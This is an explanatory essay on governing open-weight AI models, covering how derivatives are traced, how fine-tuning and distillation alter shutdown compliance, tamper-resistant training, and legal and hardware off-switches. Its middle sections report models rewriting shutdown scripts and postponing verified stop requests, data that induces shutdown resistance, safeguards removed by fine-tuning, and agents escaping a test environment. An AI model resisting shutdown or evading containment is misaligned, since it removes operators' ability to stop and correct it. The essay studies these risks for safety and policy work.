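*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap with a general index of AI capability. It counted back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, looked only at cyberattack skills. It compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, including one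 that takes 32 steps to break into, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI to GLM-5.3.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Cyberattack tasks (AISI) |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days | General index (Raschka) |
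| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Cyber index (Barry) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 4, 2026 | 64 days | General index (Raschka) |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 1, 2026 | 175 days | General index (Raschka) |

Other general measures give fairly similar lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. AISI had found a lag in cyber skills of 6 to 10 months for models released in 2025, so that gap had narrowed by July. But AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the big jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

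In Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, higher than any public closed model before Fable 5.1, including Anthropic's Fable 5. The US government had Fable 5 suspended for everyone in June. Less than five months later, anybody could download a model that scored higher and that no one could switch off. A single overall score doesn't show that Kimi is as good as Fable 5 at whatever worried the government. Still, shutting down a closed model probably keeps its general level of ability out of uncontrolled hands for months rather than years.

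### Recognising a derivative from its weights

Suppose someone at Larkfield finds Egret, the stranger's fine-tune of Heron, and wants to know where it came from. They could start with the parent tag, but it is optional and Hugging Face doesn't verify it. People who have copied a model against its licence also have a reason to leave the tag blank.

If Larkfield can download Egret, it can compare the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each number only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples the same positions in both files and calculates a similarity score, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. A 4-bit version of Mistral's 7-billion-weight model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool needs only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte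 model and takes about two minutes.

One tool for identifying a model's parent was tested by its own developers on 15 real models whose publishers had documented their parentage, with eight candidate parents for each. It found all 13 true pairs and raised no false alarms on the 107 unrelated ones. That is a good result, but the test was small. Even with no errors in 107 tries, the actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 3 percent.

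Zhu and colleagues built a more statistically rigorous test of whether two models are related. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change what the model computes. Training also starts from random numbers, so there is no reason for the fifth unit in one model to resemble the fifth unit in a separately trained one. The test pairs the most similar units in two models and checks whether the pairs fall in the same order. The order is random for unrelated models, but in a model and its fine-tune the fifth unit matches the fifth, and so on. The test gives an exact p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would line up this well by chance, so whoever runs it can set the false-alarm rate in advance.

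The test identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models with Llama 2's design. One derivative, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent as many as Llama 2's original training used. If a model only just met SB 1047's computing threshold, fine-tuning it in the same proportion could have created a legally new model, but the new model's weights would still have revealed its origin.

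Deliberate disguise is a bigger problem than ordinary fine-tuning. Shuffling the model's units after fine-tuning defeats the test without changing the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues therefore wrote a second test, which first matches units by how they respond to the same inputs. It separated related from unrelated models even after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch, but unlike the first, it doesn't give exact p-values. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that their own tool would work against someone determined to evade it, and they point out that attackers have beaten fingerprints once thought robust.

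Merging makes a model harder to trace because the result has several parents. When the merge is a simple weighted average, Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate each parent's share from the weights. For one merge with a published recipe, their estimates came within 0.011 of the true values. It is harder to tell whether a model is a merge at all. To test this, they score how much better a mixture explains the weights than the best single parent does. An exact merge scores close to 1, a merge fine-tuned afterwards about 0.4, and a fine-tuned model that isn't a merge about 0.25. Their cutoff is 0.30, which leaves little room for error.

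In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that earlier weight tests are good at detecting a shared parent but poor at detecting looser relationships, such as two sizes of model from the same company. That weakness matters less for shutdown, because a smaller model that a company trained separately isn't a derivative. Weight comparisons can't identify distilled students at all, and will class a student of Heron as unrelated to it.

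### Recognising a derivative from its answers

If Egret's maker offers it only through a website, Larkfield can't see the weights and has to work from the answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random snippets of text to the suspect and the possible parent. They record how often both models continue with the same token:

μ = (snippets that both models continue with the same token) / (all snippets)

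A high μ is weak evidence on its own, because unrelated models often agree too. The test therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models that can't be its parents. It reports a match only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent more often than with any control, by more than chance would explain.

On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 3,000 snippets each, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the real matches, and 90 to 95 percent of the matches it reported were real. Using more snippets found more derivatives but also produced more false matches. With only four controls, the share of reported matches that were real fell to 55 percent on one set of models and below 10 percent on the other. Heavy fine-tuning can also remove the resemblance that the test relies on. The largest models in the study had 4 billion weights, about a hundredth of the size of Llama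 3.1 405B.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) later compared several of these tests on 770 pairs of models and found much weaker results. Each test was set to raise false alarms on 1 percent of unrelated pairs. The test from Nikolić and colleagues caught 19.4 percent of the related pairs. The method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) caught 7.1 percent, although in its developers' own trials it had caught about 90 percent of fine-tunes with almost no false alarms.

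The main cause seems to have been prompt format. A chat service wraps each question in a template before the model sees it, while the parent may have received plain text, and this difference was enough to hide the resemblance. When Zhang and colleagues sent plain text to every model, the best of the older tests caught 81.6 percent. But an investigator usually can't do this, because the company running the service chooses the template.

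Their own method, Stemma, looks for shared mistakes, much as a teacher does to spot copying. It picks 40 multiple-choice questions on which the parent model confidently gives the same wrong answer, whatever order the options come in, and an unrelated model rarely does, then asks the suspect model those questions. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 87.8 percent of related pairs, including fine-tuned, merged and quantized models. Given how the older tests performed when other researchers tried them, someone else should repeat this result before anyone relies on it. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that no one was trying to evade the test, and they advise against using it as the sole basis for enforcement. A student distilled from Heron might pick up Heron's mistakes too, so a match wouldn't prove that anyone had copied the weights.

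### Finding every copy

All of these tests can only check a model that someone already suspects is a copy. Larkfield can test Egret once it has come across it, but to list every copy, Larkfield would have to search for them.

Searching Hugging Face is feasible. Checking its 2.9 million models at two minutes each would take about 11 years over a single connection, or 40 days over a hundred. False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose 2,000 of those models are derivatives of Heron, and Larkfield tests all 2.9 million with Stemma's error rates. It would find about 1,760 of the derivatives and miss 240. It would also flag about 29,000 unrelated models, so only about 6 percent of the flagged models would come from Heron. Because the weights are public, Larkfield could then compare them directly with Heron's and rule out most of the unrelated ones.

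Hosted copies take more work. Larkfield would have to open an account with each company and question every model the company sells, whatever its name. It could do this for the well-known hosts, but a business that has built Heron into its own product may never disclose that.

Even a confirmed match identifies only the model's family, not the person responsible. Everyone who downloaded Heron has the same file, so a leaked or misused copy could have come from any of the 40,000 downloads. If Larkfield had hidden a different mark in each contracted partner's copy before handing it over, it could at least tell whose copy had leaked.

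None of these methods can trace a copy on a private computer, because Larkfield can't compare weights the owner hasn't published or send questions to a model it can't access. This is true whether the person holding the copy is a thief who runs Heron only for their own purposes or a student who saved the file to a laptop and told nobody.

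## What fine-tuning and distillation do to shutdown behaviour

If Larkfield traces Egret's origins to Heron, it still doesn't know whether Egret will stop when its operator asks, even if Heron did so in a thousand tests.

### What a weights file leaves behind

Somebody who downloads Heron does not get Larkfield's servers, monitoring or stop command. They can build equivalents, but Larkfield's test of its own stop command does not show whether theirs works.

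Some safeguards that look like part of a model are separate programs too. *The Law of Stop* (2026), by the law professor Oren Perez, explains that Fable 5, one of the two models Anthropic suspended in June, was the same model as the more restricted Mythos 5. Fable 5 ran behind classifiers, programs that sorted requests by topic and sent those about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A thief who took only the weights would have had the model without the classifiers.

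An exact copy of Heron keeps the original's trained compliance with shutdown requests, so it will respond as the original would if it gets the same input through the same software. But any request to stop now has to come from the person running the copy. Compliance protects that person, and anyone the copy could harm, when the model works as an agent with enough access to interfere with its own shutdown.

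### Palisade's shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether thirteen leading models would let a script shut them down in the middle of a task. Each model solved short maths problems on an isolated test computer, fetching them one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next fetch would shut the machine down. Palisade counted a model as complying if it let this happen with the task unfinished, and as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown, for example by rewriting the script, and carried on.

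The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. He doesn't find this surprising, since Palisade had told them to finish a task and given them no reason to value the shutdown more. When the user's message asked them to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task. Its resistance fell to 2 percent only when it was told that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

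Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argued in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* that unclear instructions explained the result. They rebuilt the experiment for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored it more strictly, counting anything other than an immediate fetch as non-compliance, even if the model was only trying to save its work. Gemini complied in 7 percent of 1,000 runs. When warned in advance that it should accept a shutdown, it complied in 84 percent. Compliance rose to 100 percent when they then stated that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others and explained which command to use. It stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced with a newer one.

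The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the maths. Consistent with these results, Gemini's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 89 percent of the runs where it failed to comply despite the advance warning.

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week student project, repeated both findings on a small scale using Palisade's code. o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 percent in Palisade's much larger sample. With the clarified instructions, it resisted in none of 100 runs, though a true rate of up to 3 percent could still produce that result.

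Commenters on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post thought the explanation missed the point. They worry about exactly this kind of system, one that avoids shutdown so that it can finish its task, because almost any task is easier to finish if the system is still running. Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied that an operator who can set the goal in plain language can also set a limit on it. They didn't rule out some weak tendency towards self-preservation, and they treated the original result as a real warning about accidents. In February 2026 Palisade Research reported a similar experiment with a robot. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced the resistance, but didn't eliminate it in simulated trials.

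The most important result for copies, which neither side disputes, is that rewriting the instructions can raise compliance from 7 percent to 100 percent without changing the weights. Developers usually put standing instructions of this kind in a system prompt, which is text that the operator's software places before each conversation and isn't part of the weights. Suppose Larkfield tests Heron with a prompt that gives shutdown top priority, gets a perfect score and publishes the model. If a downloader writes a different prompt, the model's compliance rate is unknown, even though the weights are unchanged.

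### Compliance and the software around the model

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models in more settings. They took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one short, inserted a request to stop and observed what the model did next. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the task had used 95 percent of its budget. Each model faced six such requests at ten points in each task, with 50 tasks from each of three collections.

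The models also had a way to check who sent the request. The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and passes it messages, could verify a digital signature on the request. A smaller set of runs had neither a signature nor a way to verify one.

| Model | Did not stop, check available | Did not stop, no check | Did not stop, recorded developer sessions with check |
|---|---|---|---|
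| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 0% |

The first two columns come from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, the three models that most often failed to stop when they had the check, are also the ones whose weights anyone can download.

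Fable 5's rate rose from 0 to 23 percent when the check was missing. Like the system prompt, the check is part of the operator's software, so a copy running in a simpler harness could behave quite differently from the one its developer tested. Training a model to stop for everyone isn't a good solution either. Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read while working. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

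In the recorded developer sessions, 61 percent of the failures to stop came after the harness had verified the signature on the shutdown request. Kimi postponed one verified shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

A theorem in decision theory may explain why unfinished work might have this effect. The theorem, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley and set out by Thorstad, concerns an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose the agent values finishing a task at 1 and being shut down at 0. If it leaves the button alone, somebody has a 50 percent chance of pressing it, so the agent's expected value is 0.5. If interfering cuts that chance to 10 percent, the expected value rises to 0.9. Under Thornley's assumptions, any agent that prefers the outcome in which it keeps running will interfere.

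One of those assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results of interference, not the interference itself. Thorstad points out that preferences can also depend on whether anyone has made a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. Trained compliance is presumably a request-dependent preference like this, and since training produced it, more training could weaken it.

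### Compliance after further training

Egret's maker wanted a model that was good with medical notes and had no reason to remove Heron's willingness to stop. But fine-tuning on one subject can change behaviour in others, and several studies have found effects on shutdown behaviour. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of gaming the marking scheme in harmless tasks, such as writing a poem. One of the models, GPT-4.1, then also gave answers about evading shutdown, although the training examples had nothing to do with shutdown.

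Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that, after fine-tuning, made a model show one of eight behaviours more often, including resisting shutdown. For each candidate set, they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, asked it 75 to 96 test questions and had another AI model score the answers. They kept a dataset only if the behaviour increased by more than chance variation in the original model could explain. They ended up with 6,575 datasets.

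Shutdown resistance was a common by-product. The researchers closely examined 64 datasets and had designed eight of them to produce it, but about 43 (67 percent) did. The search had already picked out datasets with side effects, so this rate doesn't apply to fine-tuning in general. Part of the increase may also come from a change in style. The original model often responded to questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a stock refusal, and Ye and colleagues think fine-tuning made it more willing to answer them.

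Most of the side effects seen in the small model also appeared in other models. The researchers fine-tuned five others, with up to 14 billion weights, on the same data, and 72 percent of the datasets produced their intended behaviour in all five. The effects were often modest, though, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning.

These effects are also hard to predict. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read samples of the data and guessed which behaviour each set would cause. They were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The best AI model tested was right 86 percent of the time, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown". Large developers miss such effects too. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's discovery, made only after deployment, that business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model more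 dishonest. So Egret's maker can't establish that the medical notes are harmless by reading them, and would have to test Egret.

Asking Egret questions wouldn't be enough. Ye and colleagues scored single answers to single questions, and a model that writes defiantly about shutdown may have no means of resisting one. A questionnaire would also miss a model that promises to stop and then carries on working, which is probably the worse error. In the ShutdownMod tests on Terminal-Bench, the model formally refused or postponed the shutdown in only 29 percent of the failures to stop. In most of the others it issued another command for the task, often with a reason for carrying on, such as doubt that the request was genuine.

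Palisade's experiments came closer to measuring action, because the models could change files on the test machine. The ShutdownMod benchmark tests recorded the command a model proposed but didn't execute it. None of these experiments compares what a fine-tuned model says about shutdown with what the same model does when its operator tries to stop it. Larkfield would need that comparison before it could rely on a model's answers alone.

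Perez argues that resistance to shutdown has already occurred outside the laboratory. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment, and 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face's systems. This is good evidence that agents can defeat controls meant to contain them, but weaker evidence about shutdown, because the agents were trying to understand the program that scored them, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion.

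### Training that resists tampering

People can also deliberately remove a model's trained safeguards by fine-tuning it. Tamper-resistant training changes the weights before release and is meant to reduce the effect of later fine-tuning on those safeguards.

To make a model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, developers can simulate the attack during training. They fine-tune the model to misbehave, measure how well that worked, and adjust the original weights so that the next attempt works less well. Other methods disrupt the internal activity that comes before a harmful answer, which leaves less for an attacker to restore. Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether. That could make a stolen copy less dangerous, but it doesn't affect whether the copy stops when told to.

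*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models had defences built in by the defences' inventors. All 21 lost their safeguards to at least one attack while keeping most of their general ability. One defence somewhat improved the worst-case result, but the defended model was much worse at answering ordinary questions even before any attack. Tuning the defences more carefully helped against a deliberately weakened attack but made little difference against a full-strength one. Fine-tuning on harmless data also unintentionally eroded the safeguards.

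These results are more pessimistic than those the defences' inventors tend to publish. Hossain and colleagues explain that each team has usually chosen its own attacks and measure of success, and that outside testers have broken defences much sooner than the inventors reported. Most of the models in their study were small, with up to 8 billion weights, but the two larger ones were about as easy to tamper with.

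TamperBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. Compliance with shutdown might survive tampering better or worse than refusal does, but it seems unlikely to survive much better, since developers train both behaviours in similar ways and nobody designed these defences with shutdown in mind. A developer that wants to claim a released model will keep complying with shutdown would need to test this after tampering, and the refusal results give little reason for confidence.

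### How a student learns from a teacher

Unlike a fine-tuned copy, which starts with the original model's weights, a distilled model may never have contained any of them. For example, a rival company, Ashgrove, could pay for access to Heron and train its own model, Wren, on Heron's answers.

A language model works by giving every possible next token a probability. Distillation adjusts the student so that its probabilities come closer to the teacher's. The standard way to measure how far apart they are, for one position in a text, is this loss, which training tries to make small:

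L = (1 − α) · [−ln q(y)] + α · T² · Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

- y is the token that really comes next in the training text, and q(y) is the probability that the student gives it.
- pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token i, both calculated at temperature T. The sum Σᵢ runs over all tokens.
- T, the temperature, evens out the probabilities when it is above 1, so that the student learns more from the teacher's less likely choices. Multiplying by T² stops this from shrinking the second term's influence on training.
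- α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the teacher's opinion gets compared with the real text.

In this example, the vocabulary has three tokens and the unfinished sentence is "The nurse gave the patient a". The real next word is "pill", T is 1 and α is 0.5.

| Token | Teacher (p) | Student (q) | p ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pill | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.2355 |
| drink | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.0811 |
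| chair | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.0693 |

The last column adds up to 0.0851. The student gave the right word a probability of 0.5, and −ln 0.5 is 0.6931, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.6931 + 0.5 × 0.0851 = 0.3891. Training changes the student's weights slightly to reduce this loss. If the student's probabilities move to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the teacher's part of the loss falls from 0.0851 to 0.0227, and the whole loss falls to 0.2668. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities would be about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the student would get a stronger signal that "drink" is a better guess than "chair".

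If Ashgrove can see only Heron's text and not its probabilities, it can treat Heron's words as the correct ones and use the first term alone. Heron will write "pill" in about 70 percent of its completions of this sentence, so with enough samples, training still pushes Wren towards the same three probabilities.

The formula doesn't include the teacher's weights, so Wren can have fewer weights than Heron and a different internal design. Wren needs Heron only while Ashgrove is collecting answers. If Larkfield later ends every process and deletes every file, Ashgrove can't collect new answers, but Wren keeps running.

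Wren may not pick up Heron's trained compliance either. It learns from the Heron answers that Ashgrove collected, and if these were mostly about mathematics and code, few will show Heron stopping on request. Wren's behaviour at shutdown would then depend mainly on Ashgrove's own training. A shutdown result for Heron is therefore even weaker evidence about Wren than about Egret.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

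A student can sometimes pick up more than its training data seems to contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. Other students came to prefer a particular tree or picked up misaligned behaviour, meaning broadly that they acted against what developers and users want. The effect also appeared when the training data was computer code or written reasoning.

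The effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same model, and it generally failed when they came from different ones. A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose both models begin with identical weights and the teacher's then shift by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes a little. On any input, even a list of numbers, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own shift is

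Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the step can't move the student's weights further from the teacher's, and it will usually bring them a little closer. That can pass on traits unrelated to numbers. If the two models started from different weights, the difference between them isn't small, so the calculation doesn't apply.

The calculation doesn't establish how large the effect is, and newer work suggests it is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-weight models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small add-on. The effect appeared with medium-sized add-ons, weakened when they were very small or very large, and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights.

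The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student model trained on the outputs of a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13 percent with no system prompt. The rate before training was 9 percent. Nief and colleagues couldn't check OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

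Wren is probably safe from hidden transfer, since Ashgrove started from its own model. Hidden transfer is more likely within Heron's family. If Egret had become resistant to shutdown and someone fine-tuned a fresh copy of Heron on text that Egret wrote, filtering out every mention of shutdown might not be enough to keep the copy from becoming resistant too. But a preference for cats is much simpler than a tendency to resist shutdown, and Ye and colleagues found that methods based on subliminal learning worked best for preferences and less well for open-ended behaviours.

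### Distilled models in law

SB 1047 didn't count distilled students as derivatives, so the bill would have covered Wren only if Wren's own training had passed the thresholds for a covered model.

New York went further at first. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which sets safety and transparency rules for the largest AI developers. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that this version defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one distilled from such a model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. The act defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. Read literally, that definition excludes a model as large as the one used to train it.

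Suppose Ashgrove spends $8 million on computing power to distil Heron into Wren, which is smaller but about as capable. By Jack Clark's estimate of 2024 prices, this would buy roughly 10^25 operations, a tenth of the main threshold. Under the December text, Wren would still have been a frontier model. Ashgrove would have had duties for Wren if it was also a large developer, which required spending more than $100 million in total on computing power. Larkfield would not have had to do anything about Wren.

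New York then amended the act to follow California's newer AI law more closely. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the final text drops both the provision on distillation and the $100 million cost threshold for a frontier model. Wren, however capable, no longer counts as a frontier model unless its own training is large enough. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The change makes the law simpler for companies that operate in both states, but it also removes a rule suited to distillation, since a student can be powerful because of training its developer didn't have to pay for.

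Politicians in Washington have treated distillation mainly as theft by Chinese companies. In October 2026, members of both parties proposed a bill that would have the standards agency NIST develop guidance on countering foreign distillation campaigns (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In November, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rested on capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction. In the middle of that month, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

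Hansen also wanted the government to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. By mid-October the government had not listed any of them for distillation, and the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on the subject, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models and responded by preventing users from editing conversation history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Measures like this can slow the training of future student models but don't affect those already trained. If a student model's developer has published its weights, downloaded copies would keep running even if sanctions closed the developer down.

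## Ways to stop copies the developer does not control

Larkfield can't switch off Egret, and it can't count on Egret to stop when asked, because fine-tuning may have changed how Egret responds. Other people control things a running copy depends on, such as the legal permission to use it, the site that distributes it, the chips it runs on, and their power and network connections. Measures aimed at chips and networks reach more copies than measures aimed at licences, but they also stop a lot of computing unrelated to Heron.

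### Licences and download pages

Developers normally release weights under a licence. A developer that later discovers a danger can try to end the licence, but the wording may not allow this. Meta's licence for Llama 3 lets Meta terminate the agreement with a user who breaks its terms, and that user must then delete the model. The MIT licence, a short, permissive licence common in open-source software, has no termination clause. Z.ai chose it for GLM-5.2, which it released the day after the June order against Anthropic. According to an essay in Lawfare, Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware.

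Meta's clause also applies only to users who break the licence's terms, while a developer that finds a dangerous flaw wants everyone to stop. Larkfield could add a clause to Heron's licence requiring all holders to stop on notice, but it would have to notify them, and it doesn't know who most of them are. A bank or hospital that heard about the notice would probably comply, since its lawyers would insist. Other copies would keep running until their holders chose to stop them, and Larkfield could sue only the holders it could find.

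A download site can delete a model's page once someone identifies it, but existing copies will survive, as they did with WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Deleting the page stops a running copy only if its software downloads the weights from the site every time it starts, and the copy will keep running until it is restarted. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing advanced open-weight models, concludes that nobody can recall the files, but every running copy needs a machine that someone owns.

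### Orders to cloud and hosting companies

A model-hosting company chooses and installs the models it sells access to, so if a court orders it to stop running Heron, its staff know which processes to end. A cloud company rents out machines on which customers can run whatever they like. It knows who is paying, but often not which model they are running. SB 1047's cluster duty avoided this problem by requiring operators to be able to shut down everything a large customer ran.

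*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce rules on AI hardware, lists actions a cloud company can take against a customer who breaks the rules: suspending the account, limiting the number of chips, or refusing to deploy an unlicensed model. It cites an assessment that such controls are "highly feasible" and already "widely used". That assessment applies to cutting off a customer the company has already identified. Finding all the customers who run Heron is harder, because the tests for recognising a derivative sometimes give wrong results and a cloud company may not be allowed to look inside its customers' machines.

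Customers could instead declare what they run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which anyone who loads an AI program onto a cluster states whether it will train or run a model, and which parts of the memory will hold the weights. Software on the cluster checks the declaration, and secure hardware can sign a certificate recording the result. A cloud company with such records could look up which machines held Heron. The scheme is meant for treaties between governments that don't trust each other, and it assumes the cluster's chips have security features that reveal tampering.

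An operator that can't tell which machines are running Heron can still cut the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers unplugging a whole data centre from its main and backup supplies, or only particular chips or servers. Outsiders could confirm a complete shutdown by measuring how much power the building draws, without going inside. But a hospital that keeps its records in the same building would lose access to them. The paper therefore recommends keeping AI chips apart from other important computing.

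These orders bind only companies that the government issuing them has power over. An American court can order Amazon to stop running a model, but it can't easily do the same to a host in Shenzhen. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that Chinese companies are giving weights away to sell the services around them, much as Huawei built foreign dependence on its telecoms equipment. If this works, many users outside China will run free models through Chinese cloud companies. The Chinese government could then order those companies to shut down copies that the American government couldn't reach.

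### Bans on business use

A government could also prohibit companies from using a particular model. The ban would cover copies on a company's own servers, which an order to hosts would miss. But to comply, companies would have to know they were using Heron, and one that had bought Egret inside a medical records package might not know.

A common objection to a ban is that only law-abiding people would comply. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights. The essay compares this argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. It calls for the government to ban dangerous models that fail a mandatory safety review, whether their weights are open or closed.

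The comparison with guns is only partly convincing. Police who seize a gun leave one fewer in circulation, but a seized weights file is very easy to replace. Peng's objection is weaker, though, when the harm comes from ordinary use. If Heron recommends wrong drug doses or writes software with a hidden security flaw, most of the damage will come from businesses that don't want to cause harm. A ban would alert them to the problem and stop many of those copies. It would do much less to stop people who want Heron because it is dangerous.

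### Weights that need permission to run

All the measures so far depend on somebody finding the copy or its holder. A developer could instead release weights that run only while it keeps giving permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips with a secure device that requires a signed, time-limited licence. The chip's owner controls what information reaches the device and could block a stop signal, so the licence has to expire by itself unless the authority renews it.

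Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, lists licences for specific model weights as future work. Suppose that Larkfield's cloud partner has chips that support them. The scheme could then work like this:

1. Larkfield encrypts Heron's weights with a secret key and sends the partner the encrypted file, which is useless without the key.
2. When the partner wants to start a copy, the secure part of a chip sends Larkfield the chip's identity and a new random number.
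3. Larkfield checks that the chip is on its approved list. It then writes a permission containing the chip's identity, the random number, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the encrypted file, and the secret key, locked so that only this chip can open it. Larkfield signs the permission.
4. The chip checks the permission against the conditions below.
5. If they all hold, the chip decrypts the weights into protected memory that the partner can't read, and the copy starts.
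6. Before the permission expires, the chip sends a new request. If no valid permission arrives in time, the chip erases the key and the decrypted weights, and the copy stops.

The check in step 4 is:

run Heron only if V(K, m, s) = true, c = c₀, n = n₀, t < T and H(file) = h

- V is the signature check. It is true only if the signature s on the permission m was made with the private key that matches Larkfield's public key K, which is stored in the chip.
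- c is the identity named in the permission and c₀ is the chip's own.
- n is the random number in the permission and n₀ is the one the chip sent, so an old permission won't work twice.
- t is the current time and T is the expiry time.
- H(file) is the fingerprint that the chip calculates from the file, and h is the one that Larkfield approved. A change to even one weight would produce a different fingerprint.

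Suppose each permission lasts 24 hours and the partner's 120 copies renew at times spread evenly over the day. If Larkfield stops renewing permissions at noon, the share of copies still running after t hours is 1 − t/24. By six in the evening 30 copies have stopped, and by noon the next day all of them have. One-hour permissions would stop them all within an hour, but an hour-long failure of Larkfield's licence server would also stop every copy, including any a hospital was using.

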